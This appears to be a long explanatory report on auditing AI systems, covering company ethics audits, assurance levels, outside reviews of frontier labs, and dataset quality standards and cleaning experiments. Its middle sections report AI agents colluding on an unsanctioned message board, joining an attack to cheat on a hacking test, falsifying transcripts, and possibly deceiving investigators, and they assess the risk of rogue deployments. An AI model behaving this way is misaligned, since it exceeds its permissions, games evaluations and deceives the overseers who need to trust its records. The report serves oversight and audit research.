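The auditors assessed AstraZeneca against five ethical principles the company had published a year earlier, including that its AI should be fair and its decisions explainable. They first reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, then examined selected projects in depth. They read documents and asked managers and developers mostly open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. One employee wondered what the exercise had to do with AI. The auditors did not test any model or review code or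 datasets in detail, but the audit still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work.

AstraZeneca had trouble early on deciding what counted as AI. One manager said his team was not doing any AI projects, only "large scale analytics" with long-established statistical methods. The company dealt with such disputes by listing examples. Its rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that an analyst ran during ordinary data analysis. The company still had no inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on its business units to pick projects for the in-depth reviews, and a unit could have shown them only its best work.

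The business units also had different ideas of risk. Researchers thought mainly of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Staff in some parts of the company had not heard of the document that turned the principles into working rules.

Systems from outside suppliers were even harder to examine. The auditors asked how developers had collected and cleaned the training data, but neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could see everything a supplier had done. One employee had asked an outside partner for the data but did not get it. The city would face the same problem if it audited its own use of the ranking tool without the software company's cooperation.

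The audit had some effect before it began. Managers started discussing the principles with their teams, and business units set up controls so they would have something to show. One interviewee worried that people were preparing for the audit rather than trying to do the right thing.

A case report like this is good evidence that certain obstacles exist, and it gives a rough idea of the cost. It can't show how common the obstacles are at other companies, or whether the audit made any AI system safer, which Mökander and Floridi did not measure. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate. The report includes enough awkward detail to suggest that the funding did not turn it into publicity, but readers can't know what the company kept from the researchers.

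In his thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander warns that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify and may create a false sense of security. Someone who heard that an outside firm had audited AstraZeneca's AI might well assume that the firm had tested it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

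| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditors can conclude | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months | They found no glaring problem in the system examined | Gaps between policy and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
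| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training records; internal safety documents; staff from several departments | Months | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its procedures in the areas sampled | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models and training data; any relevant employee or decision | Several years | The company has not hidden a major training run or made a serious misstatement | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
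| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to deceive the auditors | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that auditors go from taking most of the company's statements at face value to relying mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. Only audits at AAL-3 and above protect against a company that is determined to lie. AstraZeneca's audit does not fit neatly on this scale. It lasted as long as an AAL-2 audit might and included interviews across the company, but it lacked even the basic model testing of AAL-1.

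According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access to leading models than an ordinary customer, and AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. They count among the first examples of AAL-1 a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, given enough investment.

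The costs and dates are guesses, and Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The scale is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they have taken on trust.

### Two outside reviews in 2026

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR was assessing the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally, particularly whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they ran without the company's permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have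 made them very resistant to a determined shutdown.

This pilot covered models unavailable to the public and assessed companies rather than single products, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. But its questionnaire answers are only as reliable as the companies that gave them. METR also excluded from its assessment the possibility that agents might weaken human control indirectly, without running a rogue deployment.

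After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate what its agents had done. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their seven questions were mainly about what the agents did, how they cooperated, why they acted as they did and whether they tried to hide it.

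METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how a test of their hacking ability was scored, so that they could cheat on it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier described the goal as stealing the test's solutions, but the transcripts suggest that only some agents wanted these and that this was not the usual reason. An outsider with only a record of the agents' actions would have had trouble telling the two motives apart.

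The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right evidence. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. AstraZeneca's auditors had no comparable way to check the projects they were shown.

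Several things remained beyond the investigators' reach:

- *The main model.* They could not run experiments on the prototype behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- *Most of the raw text.* There was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself played a small part in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR could not rule out deliberate deception.
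- *The integrity of the records.* The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw no large-scale tampering, but could not exclude it.
- *OpenAI's own conduct.* Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, explains in a summary of the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned remedies.

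The review also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's report covers the longer period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not check the report's claims. The investigators had better evidence about the agents' behaviour than an AAL-1 audit would normally provide, but they could say much less about whether OpenAI was managing its risks well.

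### Who pays and who controls access

METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models for its analysis, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR could say whether it thought anything important was missing, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cuts marked in the text. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

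*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI and disclosed the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. One reader on the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That criticism undervalues the investigation, but the reader was right that an auditor who refuses a fee still depends on a company that can withhold access next time.

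Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may become lenient without realising it. They cite rubber-stamping by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis and the failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Such dependence would be hard to avoid in frontier AI, where there are only a few large clients.

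Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and Brundage and colleagues call for research rather than choosing one.

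Other remedies would let the company keep paying its auditors but reduce its influence over them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Lam and colleagues list other options, such as banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, or having the government choose them.

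None of this would give an auditor access to records that a company wants to hide. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A legal duty to admit auditors would be stronger, and some state and federal proposals for frontier developers include outside audits. But there may not be enough people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations that specialise in outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including government institutes, have only a few hundred full-time staff between them.

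## What dataset standards measure

AstraZeneca's auditors asked how outside suppliers had collected and cleaned their training data, and got incomplete answers. A supplier could answer such questions more easily if it kept a record while building each dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a template for that record. The name comes from electronics, where even a simple component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

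### What a datasheet reveals

The template has about fifty questions in seven groups.

| Group | Examples of what it asks | What an auditor of the ranking tool might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset, and who paid? | The city kept the applications to fill jobs, not to train software |
| Composition | What is missing? Which groups of people does the dataset identify, and how large are they? | Only the people the city hired have managers' ratings |
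| Collection | Who gathered the data, when, and did the people in it consent? | Some applications predate the current job descriptions |
| Cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change or remove, and did they keep the raw data? | The company dropped applicants with gaps in their employment |
| Uses | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? | The records cover office jobs but not manual ones |
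| Distribution | Who may receive the dataset, and under what licence? | The company may not reuse the applications for other clients |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do users hear about it? | A corrected version exists, but the tool learned from the old one |

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, because creators who find an answer awkward may change their plans. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues oppose filling in datasheets automatically. When they tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones, such as how the creators asked for consent, so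 an auditor still has to draw the legal conclusions from the answers.

Gebru and colleagues point out that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The dataset's creators write it, and they may not know the answers or may prefer not to give them. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that documentation in public repositories was fullest on a dataset's uses and purpose and thinnest on collection and processing, which it often left out entirely. An auditor trying to explain the ranking tool's scores would need to know how the data was collected and processed. Private companies may keep better records than the people who post free datasets online, but outsiders can rarely check.

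### What Article 10 requires

Datasheets are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes some of the same work compulsory for high-risk systems. Hiring tools are in that category, so the ranking tool would be covered if the city were in the EU, although the EU has postponed the date from which the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the requirements for data, as amended up to July 2026. Most of the substance is in a few phrases:

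- *"Training, validation and testing data sets".* Developers fit a model to the first set, adjust it with the second and test it on the third. The rules apply to all three. For a system that doesn't learn from data, they apply only to the testing set.
- *"Relevant".* The records have to bear on the task. Applications for jobs that the city abolished years ago may not.
- *"Sufficiently representative".* The people in the data have to resemble those the tool will rank. Article 10 does not set a minimum number or share for any group.
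- *"To the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".* This is a duty to make an effort, so a dataset with known errors can comply if the company could not reasonably have fixed them. The Commission's own summary omits the qualification and describes the data as "free of errors", but the summary isn't legally binding.
- *"In view of the intended purpose".* The same dataset can comply for one use and fail for another.
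- *"Appropriate statistical properties".* These include properties of the groups on whom the company intends the tool to be used. Several datasets can meet the requirement in combination, so the company could fill a gap in the city's records with another employer's.

Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also applies the wording on errors to labels. In the ranking tool's data, the label might record whether the city hired someone.

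Article 10 also requires developers to take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. If the company sold the tool to a second city, it would have to consider whether applicants there differ.

The rest of the article covers how a company manages its data. The company must address where the data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, what gaps remain and what biases might lead to illegal discrimination. It must pay particular attention when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This happens with the ranking tool, because its rankings affect whom the city hires, and only those people receive the ratings that train the next version.

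The company must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This may be the most useful requirement for the city, because the company would have to explain why it thinks past hiring decisions measure ability. But Article 10 contains no formulas or pass marks.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have produced a more detailed set of documents, *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024).

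| Part | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terminology and examples | A common vocabulary and a guide to the series |
| 2 | Data quality measures | The measures, a scheme for organising them and guidance on reporting results |
| 3 | Management requirements and guidelines | Requirements for an organisation's quality management |
| 4 | Process framework | Steps for handling data quality during a project |
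| 5 | Governance framework | Guidance for the leaders who oversee the work |
| 6 | Visualisation framework | Ways to display the results |

Only Part 2 defines measures. ISO/IEC state that Part 3 does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. Following Part 3 therefore shows that a company manages data quality, but not that any particular dataset is good, much as an audit of a company's procedures does not test its product.

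Part 2 covers 23 characteristics. Fourteen of them, including accuracy and completeness, also appear in an older standard for data of any kind. The other nine, such as representativeness, balance and relevance, matter more for machine learning. European standards bodies adopted Part 2 unchanged in May 2025. Companies that follow it would be presumed to comply with the law only if the EU cited it in its Official Journal, which would make it a harmonised standard.

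Most of the measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number it applies to. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that hardly anyone uses these measures, because the standards don't explain how to do the counting. One measure of accuracy, for example, counts "syntactically accurate" values without specifying how to recognise them.

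Jung and colleagues wrote software for 20 of the measures. Some, such as the share of missing values, need only the data, while others also need a clean reference dataset or a setting chosen by an expert. The team put representativeness in a further group that software can't calculate without human judgement, because someone has to decide whom the data should represent.

They then damaged a public table of hospital records to see whether the scores would fall. In one test they replaced half the entries in each of 14 text columns with other entries from the same column. The score for syntactic accuracy fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each entry was still a valid value, though in the wrong row. A measure of whether the entries in a row fit together fell by 0.887. So a dataset can score very well on syntactic accuracy while many of its records are wrong.

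### Scoring ten past applicants

ISO and IEC sell their standards, but ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, publishes formulas for 18 measures for free in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026). The first three formulas below are ETSI's, written in words. The fourth is a common way to express representativeness.

completeness = required values present ÷ required values expected

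label accuracy = labels that match a trusted reference ÷ labels checked

coverage = required categories present ÷ required categories

representation ratio = a group's share of the dataset ÷ its share of the target population

The target population is everyone the system will draw conclusions about. For the ranking tool, that means everyone who applies for the city's jobs. Suppose half the applicants are women and the company's dataset contains these ten people. The share hired is unrealistically high to keep the table short.

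| Applicant | Sex | Years of experience | Test score | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 6 | 82 | Yes |
| B | Woman | 6 | 82 | No |
| C | Man | 4 | 75 | Yes |
| D | Woman | 4 | 75 | No |
| E | Man | 9 | 90 | Yes |
| F | Woman | 9 | 90 | Yes |
| G | Man | 2 | 60 | No |
| H | Woman | 2 | 60 | No |
| I | Man | 5 | 71 | Yes |
| J | Woman | 5 | Missing | No |

Each applicant should have four values besides the identifying letter, and 39 of the 40 are present, so completeness is 97.5%. If every entry under "Hired" matches the city's personnel files, label accuracy is 10 ÷ 10, or 100%. Both sexes appear, so coverage by sex is 100%. Women are 50% of both the dataset and the target population, so the representation ratio is 1, the ideal value.

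Yet the city hired four of the five men and one of the five women. A and B had the same experience and test score, as did C and D, but in each pair the city hired only the man. Ten people are too few to rule out chance. But if the same pattern ran through ten years of applications, the dataset would be a nearly complete, accurate and representative record of decisions that probably disadvantaged women. A tool trained to predict those decisions could learn to repeat them.

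Label accuracy misses the problem because it compares the labels with the city's own hiring decisions. If a panel reviewed the applications without knowing anyone's sex and concluded that the city should have hired B and D, label accuracy measured against the panel's view would be 80%. But the panel might be wrong too, and few employers would pay for a second opinion on thousands of old applications. Cheaper methods can look for suspicious labels, but one that learns from the same decisions may treat a consistent bias as correct.

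A company can also raise one score while lowering another. If it replaced J's missing test score with the average of the other nine, about 76, completeness would rise to 100%, but J's actual score may be far from 76. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) describes this trade-off in *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data*. It accepts such estimates for some purposes but calls for stricter accuracy where a result affects a particular person.

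ETSI tried its formulas on 32,561 records from the 1994 American census, a well-known dataset that developers use to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Measure | Result | What ETSI checked |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Missing values in 14 fields |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% | Rows identical in every field |
| Consistency | 100% | Two rules, such as that nobody who has never married is a husband or wife |
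| Label quality | 100% | The income labels of 153 people with large capital gains |
| Coverage | 100% | Whether each of five racial categories appears at all |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Women's rate of high income divided by men's |

The perfect scores come from limited checks. The label check covered fewer than 0.5% of the records, and the dataset needed only one person from each racial category to score full coverage. None of the measures reflects that women make up only 33% of the dataset.

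ETSI's "representation bias" is the impact ratio applied to past outcomes. It would be 0.25 for the ten applicants, so it picks up a gap that the other measures miss. Like any impact ratio, it can't explain the gap. American women earned less than men in 1994, so an accurate census had to show that. Hiring records with a ratio of 1 could still reflect bias if the women were better qualified.

### The draft European standard

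A European committee is writing a standard, provisionally numbered prEN 18284, specifically for Article 10. Its earlier overview, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), mapped existing rules and standards, while the new document is to contain requirements. According to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard covers how datasets are created and managed, from design choices to collection and preparation. It will define measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and will apply to training, validation and testing data for any kind of AI.

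James Davenport, who leads the drafting group, outlined a June 2025 version in a set of slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). The draft followed a dataset from planning to retirement, with separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, the labels and notes that people add. Another chapter required testing data to be independent of training data in meaning. If the company tested its tool on applications that only reworded those in the training set, the tool would look better than it is. The draft referred readers to separate standards on bias and cybersecurity for methods of removing bias and for deliberately corrupted data.

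The group left out one paragraph of Article 10. That paragraph allowed developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias. Davenport said the group omitted it because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the group lacked both expertise and earlier work to build on. In particular, the group did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The EU has since deleted the paragraph, and Article 10 now refers to Article 4a(1) instead.

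The omission is understandable, but it affects one of the hardest parts of the job. The company can compare men and women using its existing dataset. To check whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants or an ethnic minority, it needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, and clear advice on when it may collect that information would have helped.

The standard is also late. *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work to September 2024. In August 2026 the page still listed only a planned number, with no draft for public comment. Public consultation on a European standard normally takes about three months, and the drafters then deal with the comments. The standard was therefore very probably not finished by December 2026, and companies cannot gain a presumption of compliance by following a draft.

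### Whether anyone can certify quality apart from a use

A general certificate of quality would be convenient for the city, which has neither the time nor the staff to inspect 400,000 old applications, and for a buyer who wants a simple way to compare several suppliers. Recital 67 allows developers to rely on outside firms for certified compliance services, including checks on datasets.

A dataset's quality depends on its use. Suppose the company used the ten records to rank applicants to the fire service, of whom 10% are women. The representation ratio for women would rise from 1 to 5, and the ratio for men would fall to 0.56, although the records had not changed. The experience and test scores might also be irrelevant to firefighting.

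AEPD argues that nobody can set requirements for data before knowing what the processing has to achieve, and warns against "checkbox quality", which means reviewing a dataset without regard to its purpose. Its example is a salary table with seven men and one woman, which might score well if an assessor examined each record separately. This criticism applies more to the older general standard than to Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, which includes representativeness and balance. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), on data for vehicles, similarly argues that engineers can measure only particular characteristics of a dataset, not quality itself, and have to interpret those characteristics in the context of an application.

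Some facts about a dataset hold for every use, such as where the records came from, how many values are missing and whether any rows are identical. An independent body could certify those facts, as a laboratory can certify the measured properties of an electronic component without knowing what device it will go into. The body could also certify that a dataset meets stated criteria for a stated purpose. Jung and colleagues cite a study in which three organisations benefited from a data quality assessment of this sort. The slowest step was working out the rules that each organisation's data had to satisfy, and general certification would omit that step.

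A certificate without a stated purpose would not be enough for Article 10, which sets requirements for data "in view of the intended purpose". The city should therefore ask which jobs and applicants a certificate covers.

### From data scores to a system's behaviour

Measuring a dataset can reveal problems before anyone trains a model, when they are easiest to fix. If the city's records contained almost no applicants over fifty, the company would know that the tool could learn little about them, and that testing it on the same records would reveal little about how well it treats them.

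The city can't predict from the scores whom the tool will put on the interview list. The company could build two tools from the same dataset, one that predicts the city's hiring decisions and one that predicts managers' ratings, and they might rank the same people quite differently. AEPD notes that design decisions, changes made at deployment and later changes in circumstances all affect results, and it wants organisations to measure the quality of a system's outputs as well as its data. Deleting the column for sex wouldn't necessarily help either. The tool might infer sex from a career break, and an auditor could no longer calculate the impact ratio from the dataset.

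Flawed testing data can make this worse. If the company tests its tool against the city's old decisions, a tool that reproduces them perfectly will score 100%, even though it rejects every woman the city wrongly rejected. The bias that an auditor is looking for would then raise the tool's score.

Jung and colleagues offer some evidence that data scores are related to performance. They trained a machine learning model on clean data and added errors only to the test data. As they added more errors, both the scores and the model's performance fell. This shows that a model does worse when it receives bad inputs, but the experiment didn't test whether bad training data produce a worse model. To find that out, researchers have to train models on flawed and corrected versions of the same data and compare the results.

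## Experiments on finding and removing errors in data

Someone has to find the errors in a dataset before researchers can compare a system trained on the flawed data with one trained on corrected data. Developers usually use software to flag suspicious records, and more careful developers have people check the flagged records.

### How confident learning finds wrong labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method for finding wrong labels that works with any model that can give each possible label a probability.

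1. Split the records into several parts. Train a model on all but one part, then have it estimate the probability of each label for the records in the part left out. Repeat until every record has an estimate from a model that never saw it. A model that had trained on a record might simply repeat its wrong label.
2. Set a threshold for each label. This is the average probability that the models gave the label among the records that carry it.
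3. Compare each record with the thresholds. If it reaches the threshold for a label other than its own, count it as probably mislabelled. If it reaches more than one threshold, go by the label with the highest probability.
4. Have people check the records that the software has flagged. The original method skipped this step and deleted them.

Here are six more of the city's past applicants, with invented probabilities.

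| Applicant | Label | Probability of "hired" | Probability of "not hired" | Threshold reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Hired | 0.60 | 0.40 | Hired | Keep |
| L | Hired | 0.50 | 0.50 | Hired | Keep |
| M | Hired | 0.10 | 0.90 | Not hired | Check |
| N | Not hired | 0.05 | 0.95 | Not hired | Keep |
| O | Not hired | 0.45 | 0.55 | Hired | Check |
| P | Not hired | 0.10 | 0.90 | Not hired | Keep |

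threshold for "hired" = (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.40

threshold for "not hired" = (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.90) ÷ 3 = 0.80

The software flags M and O, so it estimates that two of the six labels are wrong. O shows why each label needs its own threshold. The model gave O a 0.45 probability of "hired", slightly lower than its probability of "rejected", so a rule that picked the more likely label would not have flagged the record. But this model's probabilities for "hired" are usually low, so 0.45 is relatively high. A clerk then checks both files and finds that M's label is wrong, because M withdrew before the city made an offer, but O's is correct, because the city did reject O.

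Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When they switched 40% of the training labels, a model trained on the altered data classified 60% of the test photographs correctly. Deleting the flagged photographs before training raised that to 87%. The method found 91% of the wrong labels, and 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 70% of the labels switched, it raised accuracy only from 27% to 32%.

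Those errors were artificial and followed the method's assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the record's true label. A clerk's typing mistakes fit this assumption reasonably well, but discrimination violates it because the chance of a wrong label also depends on who the applicant is. A model trained on biased decisions would predict the same decisions, so the software would miss them and might flag the records of the few women the city did hire as errors.

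### Wrong answers in test sets

Errors in test data lead people to misjudge even a well-trained system. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. They showed flagged items to five online workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

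By this measure, 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The share ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. In ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 6%, were wrong.

Workers who checked the flagged items confirmed only 51% of them as errors on average, and only 54 of 275 for CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise reports a mismatch in CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise. The software also missed many problems. Experts who looked at ImageNet pictures it had not flagged found something wrong with the labels of 16%, which would put the total share of ImageNet pictures with label problems nearer 20%. In most of these cases, though, the picture showed two of the listed objects and the label named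 only one.

Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, despite what the title of the 2021 paper suggests. The ranking changed dramatically only on the 1,428 pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on these pictures with the original labels but 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. One explanation is that large models are better at learning the labellers' habitual mistakes.

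Label errors distort comparisons between models more when they are common. Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled pictures from the test set until the share of mislabelled ones had risen from about 3% to 9%, at which point ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A city that compared two ranking tools on badly kept records could therefore buy the one that better reproduces the errors in those records.

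A more recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to report progress. A model receives a description of a fault in real software and writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI produced the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, but many errors remained in the set, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

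OpenAI went back to 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
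- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, and the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong fixes. Still, 82 problems are 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little improvement to measure.

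Some models also got past the faulty tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the problem description did not mention, and identified the later version of the software that introduced it. Models from Anthropic and Google could also recite details of the published fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed".

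### Training on raw and cleaned data

*CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) compared models trained on raw and cleaned versions of the same data. It covered 14 real datasets, five kinds of error and seven common types of model, all suited to tables like the city's records. It repeated each comparison on 20 random splits of the data and checked whether the difference was statistically significant.

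| Error | What the software did | Better results | No significant difference | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Filled the gaps, instead of deleting incomplete records | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | Changed labels using confident learning | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers, or values far from the rest | Replaced them with more typical values | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent spellings | Merged the variants | 12% | 88% | 0% |
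| Duplicates | Deleted all but one copy | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Cleaning helped more often than it hurt, except with duplicates, where the software often deleted separate records that merely looked alike. But the row for wrong labels overstates the benefit of cleaning, because it includes comparisons in which Li and colleagues corrected the test answers, and correcting those changes a model's score directly. When they cleaned only the training labels, results improved in 19% of comparisons and got worse in 22%.

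Most of the wrong labels were also artificial. Only one dataset, about clothing, had real labeling errors, and automatic cleaning made results worse in 9 of 14 comparisons on it. When people corrected the clothing labels by hand, the resulting model beat the best one that Li and colleagues got from automatic cleaning. People also did better than software at filling in missing values in a dataset of baby products, though not at fixing inconsistent spellings. This evidence comes from only two datasets, but it suggests that the city should pay for human checking where a wrong value would matter most.

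These percentages may not be exact. Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) reused the CleanML software for *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* and found a bug that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. The bug casts most doubt on comparisons between methods, so the table's totals across all methods are probably more reliable.

### Effects on different groups

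Guha and colleagues studied whether automatic cleaning also makes decisions fairer. They trained and tested 26,400 models on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease, and compared results by sex, race and age. Their two measures of fairness were the gap between groups in recall (the share of deserving people whom the model approves) and the gap in precision (the share of approved people who deserve approval).

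For missing values they made 108 comparisons between filling the gaps and deleting the incomplete records from the training data.

| What they measured | Improved | No significant difference | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 43.5% | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Gap in recall | 14.8% | 48.1% | 37.0% |
| Gap in precision | 30.6% | 47.2% | 22.2% |

In 21 of the 108 comparisons, accuracy improved while the gap in recall got worse. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have counted all 21 as successes.

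Replacing outliers usually reduced accuracy, and when it changed fairness, it was more likely to worsen it. Correcting labels mostly raised accuracy and reduced the gap in recall between groups, but it tended to increase the gap in precision. The effects also depended on which groups were compared. Filling in missing values tended to improve fairness when Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two traits at once, such as Black women and white men. These results don't show that automatic cleaning is generally unfair, but a developer can't predict its effect on a particular group without measuring it.

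One likely reason is that some groups have less complete records. Guha and colleagues found more missing values in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, so the software guessed more often about that group's members. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) points out that deleting incomplete records instead can bias the sample. Among the ten applicants in the earlier table, only J, a woman, lacked a test score. Deleting her record would cut the share of women from 50% to 44%.

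The order of the steps can also matter. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) describes a small experiment that combined cleaning with a separate step to make a model fairer. On one dataset, the result was less fair when the fairness step came before the cleaning than when it came after.

The evidence is still limited. Guha and colleagues could not tell how many of the repairs were right because no verified correct versions exist of the five datasets they used. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) still lists the effect of cleaning on fairness as a subject for research.

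### Filtering text for language models

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, so developers clean it with automatic filters. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models such as T5. Its creators started with 1.1 billion English pages from April 2019 and kept 365 million, containing 156 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

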